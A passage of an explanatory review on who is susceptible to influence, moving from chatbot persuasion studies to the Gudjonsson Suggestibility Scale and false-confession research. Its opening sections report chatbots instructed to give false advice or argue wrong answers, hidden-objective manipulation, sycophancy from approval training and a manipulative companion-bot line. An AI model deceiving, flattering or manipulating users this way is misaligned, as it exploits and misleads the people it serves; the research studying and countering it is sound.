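# Individual differences in susceptibility to influence by conversational AI

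## What suggestibility, persuasion and manipulation are

People differ in how readily they accept what they are told and how easily they give way under pressure. Psychologists have measured these differences for about forty years, mostly with police interviews in mind, where they help explain why some innocent people confess. The differences are now also relevant to conversational AI, because hundreds of millions of people ask chatbots questions every week, and some of the answers are false, slanted or shaped by the interests of whoever runs the service.

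In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people to set up a work laptop with help from a security chatbot. For the last two of the five tasks, the researchers secretly swapped in a model they had trained to give bad advice. It recommended passwords of three or four characters or a familiar name, on the grounds that modern practice no longer requires long ones. One participant ignored this and relied on what they remembered about password rules. Another rated the chatbot five out of five for trustworthiness and chose a short password. A third pressed it for a reason, never got a good one and could not decide whether to trust it, but still made a password from the names of an acquaintance and a pet.

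Fifteen people are too few to say how common each reaction is. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran a larger test with psychology students, who first answered 30 reasoning questions and rated their confidence in each answer. A chatbot later argued against the correct answer each student was most confident in (95% on average). Among students whose chatbot had argued for the wrong answer on all four earlier questions, and who never learned the right ones, 48% switched to the false answer. When the chatbot only asserted the false answer in one line, without a conversation, 16% switched.

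### Accepting and going along

Interrogative suggestibility is the extent to which a person questioned in a closed social exchange comes to accept what the questions imply and answers accordingly. Suppose a detective asks a witness which hand the robber held the knife in, when there was no knife. A suggestible witness begins to picture one and says "the right". Compliance is going along with a request or statement without believing it, to please someone or avoid conflict. A compliant witness remembers no knife but also says "the right" so that the detective will move on, and the interview transcript would be the same in both cases.

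Compliance and suggestibility can't be told apart by the words alone, so researchers use questionnaires and look at what happens later. *The relationship of compliance with immediate and delayed suggestibility* (Gudjonsson, Giostra and colleagues, 2024) reports that in an early study of 119 adults, scores for the two traits correlated at 0.55, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so the traits overlap but are not the same. In the paper's own study of 454 Italian schoolchildren, compliance correlated at 0.43 with suggestibility during the interview, but at only 0.12 with the number of false details the children included when they retold the story a week later. This is roughly what we would expect if compliant children had said yes to the interviewer but kept their own version of the story. The test doesn't separate the traits cleanly, though, because some of the answers it counts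 as suggestible probably come from compliance.

Neither interrogative suggestibility nor compliance fits chatbot use perfectly. Interrogative suggestibility, in the strict sense, applies only when the chatbot asks the questions, as an officer does in a police interview, but usually the user asks them. For this more common case, Shaw and Nave's *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial* offers the term "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Several participants in a study by Lit and colleagues looked compliant because they followed advice they distrusted, but their explanations had little to do with pleasing anyone. One, who had never configured a firewall, followed the instructions with "little confidence in their correctness" because nothing better was available. The researchers concluded that people who don't understand a topic will fall back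 on an "expert voice" even when they don't fully trust it.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Suggestibility and compliance describe the person being influenced, while persuasion and manipulation describe the method of influence. Persuasion uses reasons or appeals that the person can examine, as when a chatbot tells a smoker how far the risk of a heart attack falls after quitting and where the figure comes from. Manipulation bypasses a person's judgement or exploits a weakness in it. For example, a companion chatbot might answer a lonely user's goodbye with "nobody else understands you the way I do".

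Philosophers disagree about what makes the second case manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised 2026) groups the main theories under bypassing reason, trickery and pressure. An influential version of the first defines manipulation as hidden influence, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly defines it as influence that the target isn't fully aware of or doesn't fully understand. But nagging and guilt trips are visible to their targets, and most people would call them manipulative. The trickery theory can explain guilt trips, which make the target feel unwarranted guilt, but not nagging. The pressure theory covers nagging but not a con artist who deceives people without pressuring them. In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as either deceiving someone or playing on their supposed weakness. His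 definition covers all these cases but doesn't explain what they have in common.

This drawback seems worth accepting for research on chatbots. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) takes the same approach further. It lists features that can make influence manipulative, including concealment, exploitation of vulnerabilities and tailoring to the individual, but influence doesn't need to have all of them to count as manipulative.

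In practice, much of manipulation's effect does appear to depend on concealment. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that named the chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation, and their beliefs moved 78% less toward the objective than those of people without it. Such warnings might also lead people to discount good advice.

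A change of belief does not by itself show that a person was manipulated. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, separately measured how often a model used manipulative cues and how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict the amount of change. The researchers call their measure of change "persuasive" efficacy because a participant may have been swayed by a trick or by a sound argument. They also distinguish the harm in the process of manipulation, which fails to respect a person's reasoning even if it doesn't succeed, from the harm in its outcome, which occurs only if the person ends up believing or doing something against their interests.

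### Changing most and being harmed most

Being easily swayed by a chatbot can help or harm a user, depending on how accurate the chatbot is, so the people who are swayed most are not necessarily those who most need protection. Suppose two users would each get half of a set of yes-or-no questions right on their own. One adopts every answer the chatbot gives, and the other adopts a random half of them. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, the first user scores 90% and the second 70%. If it is always wrong, they score 0% and 25%. The first user changes more answers in both cases but scores higher only with the accurate chatbot.

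*The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how people search for information with chatbots, found the same reversal in real users. People who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot's answer was correct and less accurate when it was incorrect. Being persuaded by a good argument does not harm a person, so vulnerability should mean a lasting trait or temporary state that makes someone easier to influence *in ways that harm them*, rather than openness to influence in general.

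Traits and states call for different handling. An intellectual disability lasts, but exhaustion after a sleepless night passes in a day or two, so a system that marked an account as "vulnerable" because of that night would soon be wrong about its owner. In data from Jones and colleagues, people one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher in need for cognition, a lasting disposition to enjoy effortful thinking, gave in about 4 percentage points less often. Confidence in a particular answer is closer to a state, since it varies from question to question. Among people who started out right, the chatbot's chance of changing their minds, as estimated with the researchers' model, was 82% if they were 50% confident and 60% if they were 90% confident. The two comparisons use different units, so they don't show whether the trait or the state matters more, but they suggest that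 a personality score alone would miss a lot.

Susceptibility also depends on circumstances. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people relied on the AI less and overruled it more often when accurate answers earned a reward.

### How a chatbot is built and deployed

A chatbot begins as a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it on human approval, usually by having people choose between alternative answers and making answers of the preferred kind more likely. Because people tend to like being told that they are right, this training can reward sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on chatbot design, cites work by Cheng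 and colleagues in which sycophantic chatbots validated users almost 50% more than other people did when judging the same situations. Users trusted those chatbots more and preferred them.

Sycophancy complicates the measurement of influence. A chatbot that agrees with a user's false belief can serve the user badly by making them surer of it, but a study that counts only changes of side would record no effect. Flattery may also make people more receptive to claims they would otherwise resist. Jones and colleagues found that when the chatbot flattered a user in its opening message, the odds that the user came to accept its answer were about two and a half times as high. They did not assign flattery at random, so this is only a correlation.

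The business that runs a chatbot often did not train the model behind it. This business, the operator, writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation and that users normally don't see. A bank's prompt might restrict the chatbot to banking, and a shop's might steer customers toward its own brand. In the experiments with students, the system prompt instructed the model to argue for an assigned answer and allowed it to use false information. The students knew only that they were talking to an "advisor" who might not always be correct. Even those who discovered that it was always wrong could not tell why, and on a seven-point scale they rated honest error at 5.7 and an instruction to mislead at 5.9 as explanations.

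### Averages, moderators, Cohen's d and base rates

An *average effect* is the mean change that an influence produces across everyone in a study, compared with what happens without it. If a chatbot moves ten people by 5 points each on a 100-point scale of agreement, the average effect is 5 points. It is also 5 points if the chatbot moves one person by 50 and the other nine not at all. Most studies of AI persuasion report averages, and readers can't tell from an average which of these happened.

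A *moderator* is a characteristic that changes the size of an effect. Suppose older people's opinions move 10 points after they talk with a chatbot, and younger people's move 4. If neither group's opinions would have moved without the chatbot, age is a moderator. But if opinions moved 7 points over the same period among older people who never saw the chatbot, and 1 point among younger people who never saw it, the chatbot added 3 points in both groups and age is not a moderator. In that case older people's opinions are more changeable in general, and researchers without a comparison group would mistake this for susceptibility to AI.

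*Cohen's d* expresses the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, so results on different scales can be compared. In the Italian study, children aged 10 to 12 averaged 11.0 on the compliance scale and those aged 13 to 15 averaged 9.1, with a standard deviation of roughly 3.7 in each group. Gudjonsson and colleagues report a d of 0.54, which is medium by the usual convention (0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large). Even with a medium difference, group membership is a weak predictor of an individual's score. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen younger child would be more compliant than a randomly chosen older one about 65 times in 100.

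A *base rate* is how common something is in a population. If 50 of every 1,000 users are highly susceptible to influence, the base rate is 5%. A detector that catches 40 of those 50 and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else would flag 95 people by mistake, so fewer than a third of the 135 flagged users would be highly susceptible. The same detector would look more accurate in a laboratory study with equal numbers of both kinds of user than it would in actual use.

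This raises three questions about chatbots: who is susceptible to their influence, whether a system can detect that susceptibility, and whether it should act on what it detects. The oldest evidence on who is susceptible comes from police interviews, where a human asked the questions and the answers could lead to a prison sentence. Whether a system can detect susceptibility depends on how common it is and how much a conversation reveals about it. Whether the system should act is partly a moral question, because the knowledge that would let a chatbot slow down for a confused customer would also let its operator target that customer for an easy sale.

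## How interrogative suggestibility is measured

In the early 1980s, courts had no objective test of how readily a witness or suspect would yield to leading questions. Gisli Gudjonsson, a forensic psychologist in London, published the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale (GSS 1) in 1984 and a parallel version (GSS 2), which uses a different story but works in the same way, in 1987. He designed them mainly to assess people who had withdrawn a confession and witnesses who might need extra care in an interview.

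### The test and its scoring

*Measuring Interrogative Suggestibility* (Bain, 2002) describes the procedure. The examiner introduces it as a memory test and reads a short story aloud or plays a recording of it. In the GSS 1 story, robbers attack a woman on holiday in Spain and take her handbag. The person being tested then repeats everything they remember, and the examiner gives a point for each correct detail, up to 40. After about 50 minutes of unrelated tasks, the person tells the story again.

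The examiner then asks 20 questions. Five are straightforward, and 15 are misleading because they assume something the story never mentioned. Most of the misleading questions invite a yes, such as "Did the woman's glasses break in the struggle?", and five offer two wrong alternatives, such as "Were the assailants tall or short?" After the person has answered all 20, the examiner says firmly, "You have made a number of errors", even if the person made none. The examiner then asks the person to be more accurate and repeats the 20 questions.

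The answers give four scores:

- Yield 1 is the number of misleading questions whose false premise the person accepts in the first round (0 to 15).
- Yield 2 is the same count for the second round, after the criticism (0 to 15).
- Shift is the number of answers, out of all 20, that the person changes after the criticism (0 to 20).
- Total Suggestibility is Yield 1 plus Shift (0 to 35).

Suppose a witness accepts 5 misleading questions at first and 8 after the criticism, and changes 4 answers in all. Three of the changes are new acceptances, and the fourth could be a changed answer to a straightforward question. The witness has a Yield 1 of 5, a Yield 2 of 8, a Shift of 4 and a Total of 9. The Total excludes Yield 2 to avoid counting the new acceptances twice.

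Shift counts changes in either direction. Someone who takes back four false answers after the criticism gets the same Shift as someone who gives four new false answers, although only the second person has become less accurate. A change has to alter the meaning of the answer, so going from "yes" to "don't know" counts, but going from "don't know" to "no" does not.

In the British norms for the GSS 1, based on 157 members of the general population, the average is 4.6 for Yield 1, 5.6 for Yield 2, 2.9 for Shift and 7.5 for the Total. The Yield 1 average means that an ordinary adult accepts almost a third of the false premises. The standard deviation of the Total is 4.6, so the witness with a score of 9 is only about a third of a standard deviation above average. Teenagers score higher, mainly because they change more answers. Boys aged 11 to 16 averaged 4.9 on Shift and 10.4 on the Total in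 a study that Bain uses as a norm for adolescents.

### The Gudjonsson and Clark model

In 1986 Gudjonsson and N. K. Clark proposed an explanation of why people accept false premises under questioning. As Bain describes it, a suggestible answer requires uncertainty about the right answer, trust that the questioner is sincere, and an expectation of success, meaning that the person thinks they ought to know. Someone who remembers the robbery only vaguely, assumes that a psychologist asks fair questions and feels that a good witness would have noticed the glasses will probably say that they broke. A person with a clear memory of the story is more likely to notice that it contained no glasses. A suspicious person checks each question for a trick, and a person comfortable with not knowing says "I don't know".

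Most people could become suggestible under these conditions, according to the model, but they differ in how they cope. Some examine each question critically, and others avoid the effort and give whatever answer seems plausible. Gudjonsson found in 1988 that people who coped by avoidance scored much higher. Forester and colleagues found no such relationship in 2001 using a standard coping questionnaire.

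The criticism between the two rounds adds to the uncertainty because it comes after all 20 questions, so people can't tell which answers the examiner objects to. Those who accept the criticism tend to become anxious, lose confidence in their memory and look to the examiner for cues. Those who reject it carry on as before or become warier, and a few treat it as a challenge and answer more carefully. People probably react in all these ways, but this part of the model is hard to test because almost any effect of criticism is compatible with it unless researchers can predict who will accept the criticism.

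Gudjonsson has since named the main mechanism as source confusion, in which a person mistakes a detail from a question for part of the story. Polczyk, Kuczek and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Interrogative Suggestibility Revisited*, which reports three experiments with 574 Polish adults. After the GSS 2, the researchers went through the questions again and asked whether the relevant information had been in the story. Participants had accepted the suggestion 74% to 88% of the time on the standard version of the test when they wrongly believed that it had, and 15% to 30% of the time when they correctly said that it had not.

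Source confusion therefore explains much of Yield but not all of it. The participants knew by then that the test was about suggestibility, so some may have recognised the false details only in hindsight. Others may have doubted their memory and assumed the question was right, or gone along with a premise they didn't believe.

### Compliance and delayed suggestibility

Gudjonsson developed a separate questionnaire for compliance, the Gudjonsson Compliance Scale, which consists of 20 true-or-false statements such as "I give in easily when I am pressured". Gudjonsson and colleagues report in their paper on Italian schoolchildren that adults in the original study who took it twice, one to three months apart, got very similar scores (a correlation of 0.88).

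The scale relies on self-report, so a defendant who wants to seem easily led can choose answers that give that impression. The GSS is harder to fake because its purpose is less obvious, though people can still try. When Bain told participants to fake suggestibility, they produced an unusual pattern of scores. She suggests that a high Yield 1 score with no other raised score may indicate faking.

Delayed suggestibility is the number of false details from the questions that people include when they retell the story a week later. The Italian schoolchildren accepted an average of 7.5 of the 15 false premises, but a week later their stories contained an average of only 0.7 false details from those questions. The second figure probably understates what they had come to believe, since they also recalled only about 11 of the 40 true details. The children's responses during the interview were weak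 predictors of delayed suggestibility, which correlated at 0.22 with Yield 1 and had no reliable relationship with Shift.

### Reliability and correlates

Different scorers almost always agree on how to score a person's answers, with correlations of 0.95 or higher. The questions are less consistent with each other. Psychologists often measure this consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which normally runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when people who score on one question also tend to score on the others. In the original study of the GSS 1, alpha was 0.77 for Yield 1 and 0.67 for Shift. These values are acceptable for comparing groups but leave a fair amount of error in one person's score.

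It is harder to test whether people get the same score twice, because they remember the story and may have worked out the test's purpose. Examiners can use the GSS 1 on one occasion and the GSS 2 on another. According to Bain, scores on the two versions correlate, but consistently less strongly for Shift than for Yield.

The other way to check a test is to see what its scores correlate with. The table gives these correlations for several groups. The Polish figures come from the 145 people in the experiments by Polczyk and colleagues who took the standard test and whom the researchers did not try to make more resistant. The figures for Italian adults come from *How do omission and commission errors of trait memory distrust relate to...* (Gudjonsson, Giostra and Vagni, 2026), a study of people's confidence in their own memory.

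| Characteristic | Group | Correlation with Yield 1 | Correlation with Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of the story | 145 Polish adults | −0.42 | −0.24 |
| Compliance | 119 adults in the original study | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Compliance | 454 Italian schoolchildren | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Compliance | 229 Italian adults | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Compliance | 145 Polish adults | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Distrust of memory: false memories | 229 Italian adults | 0.34 | 0.10 |
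| Distrust of memory: forgetting | 229 Italian adults | −0.02 | 0.21 |
| Anxiety at the time | 145 Polish adults | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Self-esteem | 145 Polish adults | 0.03 | −0.06 |

Poor memory of the story is the most dependable correlate of suggestibility. Low intelligence also correlates with suggestibility in most studies, somewhat more often with Yield than with Shift. Gudjonsson found this correlation in groups with a wide range of IQ scores but not among people of average and above-average intelligence. The difference is mostly between people well below average and everyone else, so an IQ score would be little help in predicting the suggestibility of two typical university students.

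Studies disagree about whether anxiety is related to suggestibility. In an early study, anxiety at the time of testing correlated at 0.69 with Shift but did not correlate with Yield, which suggested that anxious people give way to criticism in particular. But in a 1995 study of 161 suspects at police stations, Gudjonsson and two colleagues found that suggestibility was more consistently related to a general tendency to be anxious than to anxiety at the time. Polczyk and colleagues found no relationship between suggestibility and anxiety at the time of testing, and they count more studies that found no link to anxiety than studies that found one.

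The evidence on self-esteem is similarly mixed. Early studies found that people who felt powerless or incompetent were more suggestible, as the model predicts. Hooper and colleagues' 2016 review included nine studies, of which five found a relationship between self-esteem and at least one part of the test and four found none. The studies defined self-esteem in different ways, which may explain some of the disagreement. The evidence for broad personality traits such as extraversion is no stronger. Bain found no correlation between three such traits and any GSS score, though with only about 54 people she could have missed a modest one.

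Memory distrust, a newer candidate, means doubting one's own memory and relying on other people's accounts. Psychologists first described it in suspects who came to believe they had committed crimes they could not remember. Gudjonsson, Giostra and Vagni measured it as a lasting trait with two questionnaires. One measures how prone people think they are to remembering things that never happened, and the other measures how good they think they are at remembering facts and events. People who feared false memories had higher Yield scores and, a week later, more planted details in their stories (a correlation of 0.33). People who worried about forgetting changed more answers after criticism but did not accept more false premises.

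The result for Yield makes sense, because people who believe that their memory invents things have a reason to accept the questioner's account of what happened. But the study can't establish whether distrust causes suggestibility, because poor memory could cause both. People with more distrust of either kind recalled less of the story, but fear of false memories still predicted Yield after the researchers controlled for recall. Polczyk and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Dudek and Polczyk that found no evidence of a link between memory distrust and interrogative suggestibility.

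Psychologists often describe Yield as the more cognitive score and Shift as the more social one, driven by anxiety about the examiner's disapproval. The correlations with recall and fear of false memories fit this description, as does the early finding on anxiety. Compliance fits less well, because it is a social tendency and should correlate mainly with Shift. It did in the original study, but in the Italian schoolchildren it correlated about three times as strongly with Yield 1. The distinction seems right as a rough tendency, but a high Yield score does not prove that someone has a weak memory, or a high Shift score that they are socially anxious.

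### How stable a score is

The case of Engin Raghip shows how much one person's score can vary. In 1987 a London jury convicted Raghip and two other men, the "Tottenham Three", of murdering a police officer. He had scored average on the GSS 1 when a defence expert tested him before the trial. Gudjonsson tested him again in 1988 with both versions, 11 days apart, and found him abnormally suggestible each time. In December 1988 the Court of Appeal turned down his application because the two experts' results did not match.

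Gudjonsson (2021) writes in *The Science-Based Pathways to Understanding False Confessions and Wrongful Convictions* that he then looked for the reason and learned that Raghip had been very suspicious of the first expert, who had apparently annoyed him. The first expert confirmed this. Gudjonsson then studied other defendants who had taken the test twice. They scored higher when they got on reasonably well with the examiner and lower when they were suspicious or angry. The resulting paper helped persuade the Home Secretary to send the case back to the Court of Appeal, and Raghip won in December 1991.

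Gudjonsson was one of the two examiners, so he had an interest in defending his own result. His explanation also came after the fact. But he and Clark had already proposed in 1986, before anyone tested Raghip, that suspicion makes people resist suggestions. More worrying for the test, a low score can mean that a person is hard to mislead or just that they disliked the examiner that day.

Experiments show that the examiner's manner affects scores, though the direction varies. Bain tested 55 adults, most of them students. With some she smiled, chatted and leaned back, and with the others she looked mildly annoyed, said as little as possible and leaned across the table. She delivered the criticism firmly to everyone. Average Shift was 2.5 with the friendly manner and 4.0 with the abrupt one, while Yield 1 hardly differed. Baxter and Boon varied only how the examiner delivered the criticism,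 and found that Yield 2 and Shift rose as the examiner went from friendly to stern.

When Bain repeated her experiment with 55 pupils aged 15 and 16, she expected a larger effect but found the reverse. After the criticism, the pupils accepted fewer suggestions if she was abrupt (5.2 on average) than if she was friendly (7.3), and Shift did not differ reliably. She suspects that the pupils, who had been called out of lessons, thought the session was an exam and tried harder. Those who met the abrupt examiner also recalled more details of the story (20.0 against 16.7), which could explain part of the difference. An unfriendly manner therefore does not always raise scores. Bain and Baxter (2000), who published the adult results in *Interrogative Suggestibility*, advise examiners to practise until their results come close to the established norms.

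Instructions can change scores too. In the first experiment by Polczyk and colleagues, the examiner warned half of the participants that some questions might be misleading. On the standard test, the warning lowered average Yield from 5.1 to 3.2 and average Shift from 5.9 to 4.4. It made no reliable difference on a version with milder questions, where Yield was already lower, at 3.3. The warning also didn't reliably reduce Yield for details that people wrongly remembered as part of the story. We would expect this, because someone who thinks they heard about the broken glasses has no reason to suspect a question about them.

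The researchers tried two other ways to make people more resistant. In one experiment, participants wrote down their greatest achievements and heard that they had done well on a memory task, which was meant to raise their self-esteem. In the other, they sorted photographs of people by four categories of their own, which was meant to make them more attentive and mindful. Neither exercise lowered Yield or Shift. However, the researchers did not check whether self-esteem or mindfulness had risen, and the self-esteem exercise had reduced suggestibility in two earlier experiments. A warning is much simpler, since it takes only a few sentences.

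None of this rules out a stable trait. If an abrupt examiner added two points to everyone's Shift, the average would move but the most suggestible person would still score highest. The correlation between the GSS 1 and GSS 2 suggests that people do keep their rank to some extent. Raghip's case is a problem for the trait view because his scores moved from average to abnormal, while most other people's would presumably have stayed about the same. People probably have a lasting tendency to accept suggestions, which any single score mixes with their memory of one story and their attitude to one examiner. Of the two main scores, Shift seems to depend more on the occasion.

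### Taking the test without an examiner

A test that depends so much on the examiner might improve if a computer gave it. In *Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale* (2021), Hein, Scheuble and colleagues had 560 students take the GSS 1 on a website. The students read the story, typed what they remembered and answered the questions straight away by choosing from fixed options, including "I do not know". The criticism appeared as text.

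The students' scores were very low, averaging 1.4 on Yield 1, 1.8 on Shift and 3.3 overall, whereas German students in three earlier face-to-face studies had average totals between 6.5 and 9.2. The questions still grouped statistically much as Gudjonsson's theory implies, with the misleading questions forming one factor, but alpha for Yield 1 was only 0.43. By the usual formula, this gives each student's score a typical error of about one point, which is large when the average is 1.4. Almost everyone rejected most of the false premises, so the questions did little to distinguish between students. One question misled practically nobody in the first round, and another misled 48%.

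Hein and colleagues point out that the students could reread the story as often as they liked, which may have improved their memory of it. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the students recalled 19.7 details on average, slightly fewer than the 21.3 in the British norms. The answer options may matter more. A person who sees "neither of them" next to two false alternatives knows that rejecting both is allowed, and may also wonder why the option is there. The researchers did not randomly assign students to the online or the face-to-face test, so they could not separate these effects.

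Criticism can still lead people to change their answers when no human is in the room. Hein and colleagues list two other online versions for comparison, and people changed more answers in both than in the British norms. Average Shift was 4.3 among 41 students who took an English version and 5.3 among 442 Japanese adults who took the GSS 2, compared with 2.9 in the norms for the GSS 1. The groups differ too much for a precise comparison, but a line of text saying they had made errors was evidently enough to make many people revise their answers.

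A chatbot could stay closer to the original test than a web form does. It could read the story aloud once, wait 50 minutes, let people answer in their own words and deliver the criticism in the same tone every time. This would remove the variation between examiners that Bain worried about, but people would still differ in how much they trusted the chatbot and so in how seriously they took its claim that they had made errors. The chatbot version would therefore need its own norms and evidence that its scores agree with those from a human examiner before anyone used it to screen users.

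### One trait or several

Most of the evidence suggests that suggestibility is not a single quantity, although the GSS produces a total score. In Gudjonsson's original data, Yield 1 and Shift formed separate factors and correlated at only 0.24 among men and 0.15 among women. The correlation in the German online study was somewhat higher, at 0.35. Yield 2 correlates much more strongly with Shift (0.71 in the same study), partly because every suggestion that a person newly accepts in the second round adds to both scores.

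Polczyk and colleagues argue that adding Yield and Shift together makes little sense outside clinical diagnosis. Two people can both have a Total of 9 if one accepts nine false premises and changes no answers after the criticism, while the other accepts one false premise and then changes eight answers. A chatbot would more easily mislead the person with high Yield by asking a question that assumes something false, while the person with high Shift would be more likely to abandon a correct answer when the chatbot disputes it.

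People who remember the story poorly score higher on both tendencies. But delayed suggestibility is only weakly related to Yield and hardly at all to Shift, and in the Italian adults it had no correlation with compliance (−0.03). It seems better to treat suggestibility as several related tendencies: to accept a false premise, to change answers under criticism and to remember the false detail afterwards. A person can score high on one and average on the others, which the total score would not show.

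## Who confesses falsely, and how much depends on the person

In theory, suggestible and compliant people are more likely than others to confess to a crime they did not commit. If so, people who have confessed falsely should score higher on measures of suggestibility and compliance than people who have not. Most comparisons in laboratories and prisons show this difference, but researchers disagree about how large it is and how much it matters compared with what the police do.

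### Voluntary, compliant and internalised confessions

In a voluntary false confession, a person comes forward without pressure from the police. About 200 people did so after the kidnapping of Charles Lindbergh's infant son in 1932, according to the research review *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025). Some people who do this want notoriety and some can't tell fantasy from fact, but the most common motive may be to protect the real culprit. In one study of young people in detention, 17% said they had confessed falsely to the police, about half of them to protect someone.

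Suspects who make a compliant false confession know they are innocent but confess to escape the interrogation or to gain something, such as sleep, a phone call or permission to go home. Five teenagers in New York confessed after long interrogations in the Central Park jogger case of 1989. They withdrew their confessions immediately, but the courts convicted them and took 13 years to clear them.

In an internalised false confession, suspects come to believe in their own guilt. In 1973 Peter Reilly, aged 18, found his mother beaten to death. The police told him that he had failed a lie-detector test, which they described as infallible. He first said that the test was giving him doubts, and hours later he said, "Well, it really looks like I did it." He later described a memory of slashing her throat with a razor. Such beliefs often fade once the questioning stops, but some persist. Four of the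 six people wrongly convicted of a murder in Beatrice, Nebraska, had confessed, and two still had vivid "memories" of the crime when DNA evidence cleared them 20 years later.

According to the theory behind Gudjonsson's tests, as described in *False Confessions in the Lab* (Rassin and Israëls, 2014), compliance should matter for people who give in while knowing they are innocent, and suggestibility and a poor memory should matter for people who come to believe they did it. Neither compliance nor suggestibility has much to do with a teenager who takes the blame for a friend. A study that counts all false confessions together could therefore miss a trait that matters for only one type.

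### How common false confessions are

Nobody knows how often innocent suspects confess. The firmest figures come from registries of exonerations, which list people whom courts convicted and later cleared. Kassin and colleagues give these:

| Registry | Exonerations | Share involving a false confession | Share in homicide cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocence Project (United States, DNA cases only) | not given | nearly 30% | 61% |
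| National Registry of Exonerations (United States, 1989 to 2024) | over 3,600 | 13% | 23% |
| European Registry of Exonerations (20 countries) | 136 | 37% | up to 52% |

The Innocence Project also counts cases in which a codefendant's confession implicated the innocent person, which probably explains part of the gap between the two American figures.

These are shares of known wrongful convictions, so they don't show what share of confessions are false. Registries also leave out suspects whose innocence emerged before trial, people whose guilty plea to a lesser charge ended scrutiny of their case, and innocent prisoners whom no court has cleared. They don't include confessions to military investigators or store security staff. To calculate how often innocent suspects confess, researchers would also need to know how many innocent people the police interrogate.

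Surveys avoid some of these gaps by asking people directly. Of 2,726 pupils in seven European countries whom the police had questioned, 13.8% said they had given a false confession. Among Scottish prisoners the figure was 33%. Welner, DeLisi and Janusewski, in *False Confessions* (2024), object that nobody checked these claims and that guilty prisoners often say they are innocent. They add that most of the Scottish cases involved non-violent offences. More than 62% of the prisoners who reported a false confession said their main reason was to cover for someone else, and only 4% wanted to end their contact with the police. If the prisoners were telling the truth, a typical false confession may be to a minor offence and have little to do with suggestibility.

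At the other extreme, the legal scholar Paul Cassell estimated in 1998 that about one in 30,000 convictions is a wrongful conviction caused by a false confession. Leo and Ofshe replied that the records needed to calculate this do not exist.

### The computer-crash experiment

Guilt is rarely certain in real cases, so psychologists have tried to produce false confessions in the laboratory. Kassin and Kiechel reported the best-known experiment in *The Social Psychology of False Confessions* (1996). The experimenter warned students that pressing the ALT key would crash the computer and destroy the data, then had them type letters on it. When the computer crashed, the experimenter accused each student of pressing the key. All the students were innocent and at first denied it. The experimenter then asked them to sign a confession.

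Of the 75 students in the results, 52 (69%) signed the confession. Kassin and Kiechel had some students type at 43 letters a minute and others at 67, and the faster pace left students less sure which keys they had hit. They also had a supposed fellow participant tell half of the students she had seen them hit the key.

Afterwards another stranger, who was also working with the researchers, asked the student what had happened. Students who said something like "they accused me, so I signed" had merely complied. Those who said that they must have hit the key had internalised their guilt, and a few invented details of how they did it. Rassin and Israëls give the results for each group:

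| | Slow, no witness | Fast, no witness | Slow, false witness | Fast, false witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the confession | 35% | 65% | 89% | 100% |
| Believed they had done it | 0% | 12% | 44% | 65% |
| Invented details | 0% | 0% | 6% | 35% |

When students typed fast and faced a false witness, all of them signed the false confession, so no personality trait could explain who signed. When they typed slowly and there was no witness, about a third signed, so differences between people could have affected who did. Even in the most pressured group, a third of the students signed without believing they were guilty. Evidently, people can still differ in what they believe when a situation is strong enough to make them all comply.

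Redlich and Goodman, in *Taking responsibility for an act not committed* (2003), used the same method to compare age groups. Their 96 participants were 12 or 13 years old, 15 or 16, or young adults, and half of each group saw false evidence against them. The researchers also made the consequences of confessing more serious by telling participants that anyone who signed would have to spend ten hours retyping the lost data, but 70% still signed. Both groups of teenagers signed more often than the young adults, especially when they saw false evidence.

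People confess more readily to an accidental key press than to murder. *Testimony and Interrogation*, a review that covers this research, points out that the method can still be useful for comparing groups. We can learn little from the 70% rate about how often people confess falsely to police, but the gap between teenagers and adults is harder to dismiss, because everyone faced the same accusation. Comparing rates between experiments is riskier. In a later study, only 36% of children aged 6 to 9 signed, a lower rate than among the teenagers in Redlich and Goodman's experiment, but the studies differed in more than age.

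Rassin and Israëls found 21 such experiments, in which an average of 45% of innocent participants confessed. The rate ranged from 4% to 100%. They warn against concluding that 45% of confessions are false. Suppose the police interrogate 100 suspects, 10 of whom are innocent. If 45% of the innocent and 74% of the guilty confess, as in the experiments, about 71 suspects will confess, and only 4 or 5 of those confessions will be false.

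### Whether false confessors score higher

In 2006 a young Dutch mother, Kim V., confessed after several long interrogations to stabbing her two children. She soon withdrew the confession, saying she had made it so she could attend their cremation. An appeal court appointed three expert witnesses, who disagreed about whether her suggestibility was relevant. Otgaar, Schell-Leugers and colleagues describe the case in *The link between suggestibility, compliance, and false confessions* (2021), the most thorough attempt so far to settle the question. They pooled experiments, all versions of the computer crash experiment, with field studies of suspects and prisoners who said they had confessed falsely.

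The table gives the average differences as Cohen's d, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fits the data). The intervals for internalised confessions are calculated from the standard errors that Otgaar and colleagues report.

| Comparison | Suggestibility | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments: signed or refused | 0.33 (0.10 to 0.55) | 0.12 (−0.18 to 0.43) |
| Experiments: internalised guilt or did not | 0.00 (−0.59 to 0.59) | 0.09 (−0.18 to 0.36) |
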